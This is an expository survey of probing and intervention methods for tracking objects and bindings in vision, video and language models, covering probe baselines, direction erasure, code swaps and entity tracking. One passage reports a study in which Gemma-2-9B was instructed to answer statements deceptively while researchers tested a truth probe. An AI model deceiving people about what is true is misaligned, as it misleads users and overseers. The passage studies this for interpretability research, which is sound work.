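An object can also disappear because the camera turns away. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this case by giving ten frozen models the first 8, 12, 16 or 24 frames of video from a walk through a real room. A probe received the model's activations and a description of an object, averaged from frames in which the object was visible. It had to estimate the object's direction from the final camera position, where the object was out of view.

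| Model | Kind of model | Average error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 32.8 |
| VideoMAE | Video encoder | 36.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video encoder | 45.3 |
| MiniMax-H3 | Video generator | 56.0 |
| Aether | World model | 61.2 |
| Wan | Video generator | 62.4 |
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Vision-language model | 68.6 |
| LingBot-video | Video generator | 70.3 |
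| CogVideoX | Video generator | 70.6 |

For comparison, a random direction would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. Fast3R may have done best partly because its training data included some of the test scenes. The three best models were also the three from which a probe could best read the camera's position and orientation. This makes sense because only the camera moved, so a probe that can relate the current viewpoint to an earlier one has most of the information it needs to work out a hidden object's direction.

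A low error doesn't prove that the activations contain a memory of the object. Yin and colleagues repeated the test on four models, giving the probe only the current frame's activations and the description of the object. The error rose by about 10 degrees for both V-JEPA 2 and Wan, but by only 2 degrees for VideoMAE (95 percent interval from −6 to 10). VideoMAE's good result may therefore depend little on the earlier frames. The probe could, for instance, have learned where certain objects usually stand relative to what is in view.

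The models also showed little sign of updating a position step by step. Shuffling the contents of the earlier frames changed the error by less than 1 degree in all four models. Yin and colleagues compared the shortest and longest clips in eight models, and in all eight the error was larger with 24 frames than with 8. For VideoMAE it rose from 30 to 55 degrees. But the longer clips also end at a different point in the walk, so the extra frames may not be the cause.

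Yin and colleagues then tested whether a probe trained on real activations still worked on V-JEPA 2's own predictions. This probe estimated depth, the distance from the camera to each part of the scene, rather than the direction of hidden objects. Two steps ahead, its average error was 0.182 on the real activations and 0.246 on the predicted ones. The error on predictions was slightly worse than the 0.241 from a guess that ignored the clip and used only the typical layout of the training scenes. A new probe trained on the predictions had an average error of 0.223.

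The pattern resembles the one for the ball in the box. The predictions contain some of the information, but a readout that works on real activations can't extract it. The gap was smaller here because even the new probe was only a little better than the typical layout.

### The missing test of identity

Xie and Alanwar tested for an object's presence, and Robinson, Nayebi, Yin and their colleagues tested for its place, direction or speed. The rooms Yin and colleagues used contained many objects, but the probe received a description of the one it had to find. None of these experiments required a model to remember which of two hidden objects was which.

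The test with two worlds could be extended to do this. A red ball and a blue ball roll into two identical opaque boxes. The boxes close and either change places or move about and return to their own sides. Then both boxes open, and the predictor has to fill in their contents. The two worlds are "red on the left, blue on the right" and the reverse, and only one is possible in each clip. Two balls of the same colour would not work, because the two endings would look the same.

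Each box always contains a ball, so a predictor gains nothing by putting a ball in every box by default. The red ball should enter the left box in half of the clips and the right box in the other half, and the boxes should swap places in half of each group. The boxes must stay visible and far enough apart that the video shows which is which.

To read the predictions, the researcher would train a linear probe to tell visible red balls from visible blue ones, at both locations, using the encoder's activations. This probe learns nothing about boxes or movements. Applied unchanged to the predicted contents of the box on the left, it could give one of three clear results:

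| Score when the boxes return | Score when they change places | Likely content of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | The colour of the ball in that box |
| 100 | 0 | The colour last seen on that side |
| 50 | 50 | No colour that the probe can read |

The average over all clips is 50 percent in both the second and third cases, so the researcher has to report the two scores separately. The second case is plausible because one of the retrained predictors left a moving ball where it had last been visible.

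Both controls also apply to the network's predictions. If the boxes are closed from the start, the predictions should favour neither arrangement. In the exit control, each ball rolls past its box and leaves the frame as the box closes. If the predictions then favour a colour in that box, the cause must be something other than its contents.

A new linear probe trained on the predictions would provide better evidence here than it did for presence. As with the lamp label, the answer depends on two facts, in this case where the red ball entered and whether the boxes changed places. A trace of the opening frames would therefore not be enough to determine it.

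V-JEPA 2 as released would almost certainly fail, because its predictor loses track of even a single ball in a box within half a second. The predictor that learned to keep track of a ball in a box is a better candidate. The researcher could also apply the colour probe to the encoder's activations for the closed boxes. Those activations showed whether a box held a ball, but nobody has checked whether they also show which ball it is.

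## Testing whether the network uses the identity signal

A probe may read which ball has the lamp from a part of the activation that has no influence on the network's forecast. Suppose the next layer receives the activation h only as weighted sums Wh. If the direction v that marks the lamp satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + cv) = Wh for every number c, so nothing recorded along v reaches the next layer. A linear probe has its own weights, so it can still read v perfectly. Information can also be lost between larger parts of a network, as when V-JEPA 2's encoder registers a ball in a closed box but its predictor soon stops forecasting a ball there.

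To test whether the network uses the identity signal, a researcher has to change the signal during a run and see whether the network's predictions change. For the two balls, the relevant prediction is which side the next flash will appear on. The network must first predict the correct side in ordinary runs. If it always predicts a half-bright flash on both sides, it isn't using the lamp's identity to make this prediction, so there is no use for the test to detect.

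### Deleting one direction

The simplest change removes the probe's direction from the activation. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ,

and the network continues its run from h′. If the forecast depends on the deleted signal, it should become a half-bright flash on both sides, the best guess for a network that has lost track of the balls.

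Setting the signal to zero can introduce false information into later layers. If ŵ·h is usually 5 for the ball with the lamp and 3 for the other, a value of 0 for both may act as strong evidence that neither ball has the lamp. Setting both to the average, 4, avoids this.

A more serious problem is that deleting the probe's direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example h = (y, y), where the activation holds the same fact twice. Let y be +1 for the ball with the lamp and −1 for the other, and suppose the probe reads only the first number. Deleting its direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number. If the later layers read the first number, the forecast fails even though the information is still there. If they read the second, the forecast doesn't change even though the network depends on y.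 Neither result shows whether the network needs the information.

Jiang's remedy is to train a new probe on the edited activations before interpreting the forecast, which Jiang did for five kinds of small sequence model on three tasks. Two of the tasks are symbolic versions of a shell game. In one, the model reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which is all it would need to track in a game with two cups. In the other, it reports the current order of three items after a series of rearrangements. The third task is counting how deeply brackets are nested.

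After Jiang deleted one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the deletion lowered one transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but on the two shell-game tasks it never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 4.9 percent. A researcher who skipped the new probe might have concluded from the shell-game results that the models didn't use their record of the current arrangement.

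If the researcher instead deletes the direction from one class average to the other, which is (1, 1)/√2 in the example, neither copy remains. More generally, this deletion makes the two class averages equal, so logistic regression can only guess, for the same reason it failed on the four pairs of activations earlier. In practice, the averages of new clips differ slightly from those of the training clips, so the researcher still has to train a new probe to check. A nonlinear readout may also succeed where logistic regression fails.

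### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

A more thorough method is to train a probe, delete its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses a given property. They measured how often BERT predicted the right word after each erasure. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

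| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

(Accuracies are in percent. Word accuracy before any deletion was about 94 percent.)

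BERT clearly relied on parts of speech, but it did not seem to rely on where phrases start, although a probe could read this well. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage from erasing the property. The result for phrase starts comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts.

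Erasing one property can also remove others that are correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the erased labels back as an extra input and retraining its last layer. For both versions of part of speech, word accuracy returned to more than 92 percent, so the missing labels could account for most of the drop in accuracy.

Jiang applied repeated erasure to the shell-game tasks, and the results reversed the earlier impression. Loss here is the share of above-chance accuracy that a deletion removes, so 1 means that the model could only guess. In nine of the ten combinations of task and model, erasure caused a loss between 0.78 and 0.98, while random deletions of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.04. Two larger pretrained models, Pythia and Mamba, lost 0.71 and 0.89 on the odd-or-even task, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random deletions. If both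 had been perfect before erasure, they would have dropped to about 65 and 56 percent correct, where guessing gives 50.

Results varied widely around these averages. Pythia's loss had a standard deviation of 0.35 across four training runs. Erasure was also usually incomplete in the larger models, where the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang reached the limit of 256 deleted directions, a third of the layer's width. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on those that complete erasure would cause.

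Random directions are a somewhat weak control, because activations usually vary less along them than along the directions a probe finds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, addressed this by matching how much of the activation each deletion removed. They deleted a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both, while it solved problems stated only in text. Deleting it at a single layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a spatial task, navigating a grid, but raised accuracy by 5.6 points on logic problems. When they deleted it over a block of layers, accuracy fell 15.2 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task, and matched deletions in other directions did not have this selective effect.

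We can compare tasks in the same way for the balls. Erasing the lamp's identity should ruin the forecast of the flash but not the forecast of the balls' paths. If both get worse, the edit may simply have damaged the network. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in two models that have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Deletions based on the generation pathway selectively harmed spatial reasoning. A probe could also read spatial information in the understanding pathway, but deletions there harmed many abilities at once, so they can't show whether the models use that information for spatial tasks.

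Linear erasure also leaves any nonlinear record in place. In one of Jiang's runs, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51 percent, yet the model still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. The model may have kept the answer in a nonlinear form at that layer or recovered it from information elsewhere.

The network can recover the lamp label especially easily, because erasing it needn't disturb the separate records of the flash's side and the number of lanes, which a later layer could combine again. The network may also still have access to the early frames and to copies of the label in other patches. The researcher can make recovery harder by erasing the label from all patches, at all later time steps and in all later layers. If the forecast still doesn't change, the result shows only that the network can make the forecast without the linear signals the researcher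 removed.

### Swapping the two balls' codes

If the network forecasts a dim flash on both sides after the identity signal is deleted, the result is ambiguous, because a damaged network may also do this. Swapping the two balls' codes is a more specific test. If the network uses the codes, the forecast flash should move to the other ball at full brightness.

Let h_L and h_R be the activations for the balls on the left and right after they come out, and let v be the direction of the lamp code, with length 1. The researcher measures each ball's value along v and exchanges them:

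h_L′ = h_L + (v·h_R − v·h_L)v

h_R′ = h_R + (v·h_L − v·h_R)v.

Values of −2 on the left and +2 on the right become +2 and −2. Everything at right angles to v stays the same, including any separate record of position. If the code spans several directions, the researcher swaps the values along all of them.

The outcome can be measured as a fraction. Let D be the forecast brightness on the right minus that on the left before the swap, and D′ the same difference afterwards. The swap score is

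s = (D − D′) / 2D.

The score s is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the forecasts are exchanged completely. For example, if the forecast changes from 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left to 0.2 and 0.8, then D = 0.8, D′ = −0.6 and s = 0.875. If the network merely stops tracking the balls, D′ = 0 and s = 0.5, so damage alone is unlikely to produce an average far above 0.5.

Three controls would strengthen the result. A change of the same size in random directions should not change the forecast. The swap should not change the balls' forecast paths, and it should have no effect in clips where neither ball has a lamp.

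The researcher also needs to check that the edit transferred the identity of the lamp ball rather than one of the facts from which the network could work it out. Activations from other clips can be used to test this. The four kinds of clip (flash on the left or right, one lane or two) can all end with the same frames. Suppose the clip under test has a flash on the left and two lanes, so the lamp ball comes out on the right. The researcher replaces the activations for both balls after the screen with those from another clip, leaving the network's other activations unchanged. The side on which the network forecasts a flash then depends on the information in the replacement activations.

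| What the balls' activations supply | Replacements from: flash left, one lane | Flash right, two lanes | Flash right, one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ball has the lamp | Left | Left | Right |
| Only the number of lanes | Left | Right | Left |
| Only the side of the flash | Right | Left | Left |
| Nothing that the network uses | Right | Right | Right |

The result in the top row would also occur if the activations contained both facts separately and a later layer combined them. The narrower swap along v can rule this out if it changes neither of the separate records.

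Researchers have swapped codes successfully in still images, as Assouel and colleagues did with position codes. In a video network, a failed swap is harder to interpret, because later layers may use information from the early frames and undo the change. Repeating the swap in every later layer would help. If the network uses tags that change from clip to clip, the researcher can exchange the balls' tags without knowing which tag belongs to the lamp in a given clip.

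### Choosing the direction to edit

A swap can produce exactly the predicted change even if the network normally ignores the code. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when an edit combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the property but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the property.

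Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 when the lamp is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, later layers would move the forecast flash to the right. The network makes its normal forecast in some other way. The activation is then (1, 0) when the lamp is on the right and (−1, 0) when it is on the left.

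Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. The values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2. Moving the value from the right-hand clip into the left-hand clip gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second number has become 1, and the flash moves to the right. The edit has activated a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. Replacing the whole activation instead changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the forecast doesn't change. A researcher should be suspicious if replacing one direction has a large effect and replacing the whole activation has almost none.

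Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a language model that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for a direction that changed the answer when edited, and found one in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. This direction seemed to encode the order of the names. They also found a direction encoding the same information where the model did use it, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They accept that editing a subspace (a set of directions) can locate a variable, but argue that a change in the output isn't enough evidence by itself.

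Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits, though they credit the examples with advancing the field. Both sides accept that a successful edit changes the output, but they disagree about what it reveals about the network's normal computation.

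Part of the danger comes from searching for a direction by its effect on the output, because such a search accepts any direction that changes the output, however it does so. In the example with two numbers, a linear probe would put all its weight on the first number, and an edit along that direction would correctly have no effect. But using a probe doesn't always prevent the problem. If the first number also contained noise, and the second contained only the same noise, the best probe would subtract the second from the first to cancel the noise. An edit along the probe's direction would then change the second number too, even though it contains no information about the lamp.

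Choosing directions by the probe's weights alone can cause the opposite problem, because those directions may hardly affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

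Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 percent of statements, and deleting 54 changed it for 27 percent. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6 percent of statements, and deleting random features changed it for 1 percent. But deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading more, by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features.

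The contrast is smaller in the repeated tests. Averaged over five samples of the data, deleting the shared features changed 10.5 percent of answers, and deleting the probe-only features changed 5.9 percent. The shared features also had an advantage because they had been selected partly for their influence on the answer. Even so, the study shows that a feature's weight in the probe does not reliably indicate its importance in the model. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, so deleting these features seems to have removed evidence for "true". A successful swap of the balls' codes would instead move the flash from left to right about as often as from right to left.

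### Measuring the effect on the network's own predictions

For some of the interventions closest to object identity, researchers measured the effect with a newly trained readout. Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large uses its record of which patches belong to the same object. They used their pairwise probe to split each layer-18 activation into a "binding part", which marks the object, and a part that holds the patch's other features. They then shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image. In another test, they replaced each patch's binding part with the average for its object, using the objects' true outlines.

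| Change to the binding part | Finding categories | Finding individual objects | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | not given |

(The scores for categories and objects measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 as perfect.)

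Li and colleagues retrained the readouts after each change, so the scores for finding categories and objects measure what a new readout can extract from the edited activations, much as a new probe would. The improvement with the objects' averages is unsurprising, because the edit used the true outlines.

The training loss is better evidence, since it measures how well the network performs the task it was trained for. It rose by 9 percent when all the binding parts were shuffled. To attribute this rise to object identity, we would also need to know how much the loss rises after shuffling an equally large random part of the activations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on downstream tasks, and that their method assumes the probe cleanly separates binding from other features.

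Joseph and colleagues edited V-JEPA 2's representation of the direction in which a ball was rolling. They trained a series of probes at layer 8, removing the dimensions each probe used before training the next, and then changed the activations so that all the probes' outputs would match the same target direction. To check the edit, they trained a separate probe on other clips. Its readings were on average 83 degrees from the target before the edit, still more than 50 degrees away when the edit used one to five steering probes, and 12 degrees away when it used 20. Each steering probe used two dimensions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, so a good edit required about 40 dimensions.

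If identity, like the ball's direction in V-JEPA 2, is spread over dozens of dimensions, swapping the values along one of them may have no visible effect even if the network uses identity. The experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses the ball's direction, because the separate probe read the edited activations directly and the rest of the network played no part in the result. To test whether it does, the researcher would have to pass the edited activations through the remaining layers and the predictor, and check whether the predicted ball moves in the new direction.

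Esmati and colleagues had the video generator Wan produce 180 physically plausible scenes, adding noise to the output of one of its 30 blocks at every step. They then ran each finished video backwards through the generator and applied their plausibility probes to the activations. Plausibility scores were lowest when the noise was in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5.

This doesn't show that Wan uses the plausibility signal. The noise disturbs everything a block computes, including texture, shape and lighting, so the video may get worse without any change to a specific record of physics. The probes also learned from clips of normal quality, so they may classify a distorted video as implausible merely because it is unusual. Esmati and colleagues note that their measure may inherit the probes' biases, and they describe their results as correlational. The blocks most sensitive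 to noise were also far from block 22, where the probes classified plausibility most accurately. To test whether Wan uses the signal, researchers could change only that signal at block 22 and have people, or a program that tracks objects in the pixels, judge whether objects begin to vanish or jump.

If the network predicts activations rather than pixels, the researcher again needs a readout trained on real frames, this time ones that show a flash on one side or the other. The researcher must apply this readout to the predictor's output, not to the activations they edited.

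### When the network confuses the balls

When the network forecasts the flash on the wrong side, the probe can agree with the truth or with the forecast, but not both, so these errors provide evidence about which one the probe tracks. Correct forecasts can't provide this evidence because the forecast and the truth are the same.

Suppose the forecast is wrong in 100 of 1,000 test clips. A probe that always matches the truth scores 100 percent, while one that always matches the forecast scores 90 percent. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would prefer the first probe, even though the second may be reading the information the network uses.

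The researcher should train the probe only on clips that the network gets right. In those clips the network's forecast matches the truth, so training favours neither. The researcher should then test the probe on clips that the network gets wrong. Even 20 such clips can be informative, because random guessing between the truth and the forecast would match the forecast in 15 or more of them only about 2 percent of the time.

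*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes three philosophical criteria that Harding (2023) proposed for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A probe score addresses the first criterion, and a swap addresses the second. The third matters to Harding because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes.

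*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a relation of sameness. In its example, a network must judge whether two faces show the same expression. If the relevant part of the network represents two different expressions as the same, that may explain a wrong answer. A pairwise probe for the balls could test for the same kind of error, in which the network represents two different balls as one.

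*Representation in large language models* disagrees with Harding about the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation. Even if the definition of representation doesn't require misrepresentation, cases of it are still useful evidence, because they can distinguish a record the network uses from one that merely matches the world.

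Finding when the failure happens can also help. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) did this in *Setting Up for Failure* with networks that perform a memory task. The network sees two colours in different places, waits, receives a cue for one of them, waits again and reports the cued colour. People and monkeys sometimes report the other item's colour, which researchers call a swap error. Networks trained only to perform well didn't make such errors, even with added noise, so Radmard and colleagues trained networks to reproduce them.

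Radmard and colleagues then trained linear decoders on correct trials and applied them to trials with swap errors. The results suggested that the network had stored both colours in their proper places and made the error only after the cue, by selecting the wrong item. Recordings from monkeys had pointed to the same explanation. The experiment shows that a decoder trained on correct trials can distinguish a faulty memory from a faulty selection. But because the researchers trained the network to make swap errors, it doesn't show how a network would come to make them on its own.

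For the balls, the researcher can apply the probe at each moment of the clips that end in a wrong forecast. If the probe's output already matches the mistake while the balls are behind the screen, the network probably mixed them up while they were hidden. If the output stays correct until after they come out, the network had the right answer but didn't use it when making the forecast.

A probe's output can match the network's wrong forecast even if the network doesn't use the code that the probe reads. An error early in the network may have produced both the wrong code and, by a different route, the wrong forecast. Swapping the two balls' codes in the clips that the network gets wrong can test for this. If the predicted flash moves to the correct side, the forecast depends on the code. If it stays where it was, the code may be only another result of the same error.

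## A worked case: objects that change places

Text avoids most of the difficulties of video. When a sequence model reads a list of swaps and has to report where each object ended up, no object is hidden behind a screen, and a short program can compute the correct answer after every line.

### What the probe should predict

Objects A, B and C start in places 1, 2 and 3, which we write as ABC. Swapping the contents of places 1 and 2 gives BAC, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCA. The same two swaps in the opposite order give ACB and then CAB. A model therefore can't find the final arrangement by counting how often each swap occurs.

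A rearrangement of this kind is a permutation. If a₁, …, aₜ are the steps so far, the state is their product,

sₜ = aₜ ∘ … ∘ a₂ ∘ a₁,

where ∘ means "applied after". N objects have N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 possible states, which is 2 for two objects, 6 for three and 120 for five.

The parity of the arrangement is much easier to track than the rest of the state. Parity is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach the arrangement from ABC, and each swap changes it.

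| Parity | Possible arrangements | Place of A in each |
|---|---|---|
| Even | ABC, BCA, CAB | 1, 3, 2 |
| Odd | BAC, ACB, CBA | 2, 1, 3 |

If all six arrangements are equally likely, a network that tracks only parity can rule out three of them, which raises its accuracy on the full arrangement from 1/6 to 1/3. But in each row of the table, A is in each place exactly once. Parity therefore gives no information about where A is, and accuracy on A's place stays at 1/3. The same is true of B and C. With only two objects, parity determines the full arrangement, so a study of two balls can't distinguish a network that can follow objects in general from one that only counts crossings.

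If every line of the list is a swap, the number of lines also determines the parity. A probe that reads only the time step then scores 1/3 on the full arrangement, so the baseline should be 1/3, not 1/6. Accuracy for each object's place is a more informative score, with parity reported separately.

### Two procedures that networks learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on this problem with three and five objects. Each sequence had 100 steps, and the model had to give the arrangement after every step. The steps could be any permutation, not only single swaps, so counting the steps did not give the parity.

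Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence of two procedures that are faster than updating the arrangement one step at a time. Step-by-step updating would need a new layer for each step, and their main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers.

In the associative procedure, the first layer combines neighbouring steps into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 128 steps. After four layers, the activation for step 100 encodes how the last 16 steps rearranged the objects, but not where the objects are now. A probe for the current arrangement would do badly at that layer even if the network was working correctly.

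In the parity-associative procedure, early layers compute the parity of the whole sequence, and the network works out the rest by combining steps as before. The order of the training data alone could determine which procedure a model learned.

Linear probes gave different results for the two kinds of model. In both, accuracy on the arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, however, a probe could read parity from early layers, and at around the second layer the arrangement probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of 1/3, the value expected from parity alone. In the associative models, linear probes could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. A network can therefore represent the whole arrangement without representing parity in linear form, even though parity is a simple property that the arrangement determines.

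Li, Guo and Andreas tested what the models used with activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They ran each model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first step. During the second run, they restored the original activations at one layer, from the beginning up to some step, and measured how far the answer moved back towards the original.

In deeper layers they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the answer, as expected if the models combine steps in ever larger groups. In the parity-associative models, when the two sequences ended in arrangements of opposite parity, restoring a long stretch beyond the early layers could recover other information about the original arrangement but not its parity. The final position had already received the parity from the altered run. Probing had shown that parity was readable early, and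 patching showed that the answer depended on that early parity. Jiang's erasure experiments, described earlier, also suggest that small models use their linear record of three objects' order.

Li, Guo and Andreas caution that other procedures could produce the same patterns. The models also failed beyond a certain sequence length, and the parity-associative models stopped tracking the arrangement correctly before they stopped tracking its parity. At lengths in between, a score for the full arrangement could look better than chance even though the model no longer tracked any object.

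### Why a probe may find one object and miss another

In parity-associative models with three objects, the activations near the output formed a triangular prism. One direction encoded parity. Perpendicular to that direction, the activations formed three clusters, each containing one even and one odd arrangement.

These clusters group the arrangements either by where a particular object is or by which object is in a particular place. An even and an odd arrangement of three objects always agree on the place of exactly one object, and there are only six ways to sort the arrangements into three such pairs. Three of those ways group the arrangements by the place of one object, and the other three group them by the object in one place.

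Suppose the clusters record where B is. Let c₂ and c₃ be the codes for B in places 2 and 3, and let p be added for even arrangements and subtracted for odd ones. Then

ABC = c₂ + p, ACB = c₃ − p, CBA = c₂ − p, CAB = c₃ + p.

A linear probe can read B's place directly from the cluster. But A is in place 1 in the first two arrangements and elsewhere in the last two, and both pairs add up to c₂ + c₃, so no linear score can be positive for both arrangements in the first pair and negative for both in the second. The side-by-side probe failed earlier for the same reason. On an exact prism, logistic regression would learn only that A is not where B is, and would get A's place right half the time.

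The network's own output layer doesn't have this problem. It has to separate the six arrangements, and each is a different corner of the prism. The researcher should therefore train the probe to predict the full arrangement and score its answers object by object. This probe will get each object's place right 1/3 of the time if the network tracks only parity, but it can get all of them right if the prism is exact.

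### Exchanging binding codes

Language models trained on ordinary text also have to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

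They found that the model adds a binding code to the activations of each name and its country. The code is the same for both members of a pair and does not depend on which name or country is in the pair. The activation of a name e in the kth pair is approximately f(e) + b(k), where f(e) represents the name and b(k) is the code for names in that pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for a country with a matching code.

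Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second codes by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the codes. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the answer that matched the original text.

| Codes exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| The two countries' | 0 | 3 |
| The two people's | 0 | 1 |
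| Both | 97 | 99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same size | 97 | 100 |

(Scores are percentages.)

Exchanging one set of codes made the model attach each person to the other's country. This is evidence that the model uses the codes, which no probe score could provide. The exchange is unlikely to have simply damaged the model's processing, because a second exchange restored the original answers. The directions came from averages, not from a search for edits that change the output, and such searches are a common source of misleading results.

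Later studies examined what the codes represent. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a set of directions that encode the order in which entities appear. Moving an entity's activation along them made the model more likely to answer with a later entity's attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) described a grid of codes indexed by entity and relation. Moving an activation to another cell changed the predicted attribute. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimated the codes from half of the entities and exchanged them on the other half, so that a successful exchange couldn't depend on particular words.

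Codes for order work less well in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used a test that distinguishes three ways a model could find an answer. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the activation at the end of the second text into the first. If the activation carried "second in the list", the model should answer jam. If it carried "Ann", the model should answer ale, and if it pointed directly to the second text's answer, the model should answer pie.

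In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items instead of two, a group's position in the list controlled the model's answer near both ends. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A probe trained to predict order of mention would therefore capture only part of what links objects to their attributes.

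### What happens to the codes after a swap

In these experiments, the pairs stayed the same throughout the text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when they change. For example, a rabbit is in box R, a sock in box S and a toy in box T. An instruction to swap the contents of R and S follows, and then a question about what is in R.

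Oh and Demberg's patching experiments suggest that the model keeps the original links and applies the swap when it answers. It starts from R's code, switches to S's, and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it. The model could instead have updated all the links at once, so that R now shared a code with the sock.

In Gemma-2-9B, they traced this process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. With only those heads working normally, the model chose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of 38. Redirecting one group of the heads raised the score of the wrong object, the rabbit, by 6.79. An increase of that size multiplies the rabbit's odds by almost 900 relative to an answer whose score did not change.

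The result affects which activations a researcher should probe. These models process text from left to right, so the activation for the first mention of "sock" can't reflect a later swap. A pairwise probe on the first mentions of the boxes and objects would always give the original arrangement, however well the model tracked the swap.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for a complete record of which box held each object at the end of the text. Their texts described seven boxes and gave instructions to add, remove or move objects. In CodeLlama-13B, at the last token before the answer, linear probes for each object's box scored below 0.3 on the objects in the text, with chance at about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box scored nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5.

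Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs when the question appears, rather than keeping a running record of every box. The probe results are evidence against a linear record in a single activation, but the information could still be spread over many tokens. Li, Guo and Andreas's models differed, partly because their training required the full arrangement after every step.

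### A model that reads the swaps but loses the object

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, separated reading the swaps from combining them. They gave Gemma-4-26b a list of objects and places, followed by one to four swaps, and required an immediate answer. They asked where an object from the last swap was, where an object that had never moved was, and what the last swap had been. As a further check, they wrote the correct final arrangement into the prompt and asked for an object's place. These are the results for four objects, with 48 lists for each number of swaps:

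| Swaps | Place of a moved object | Place of an object that never moved | Last swap | Place, with the final arrangement given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
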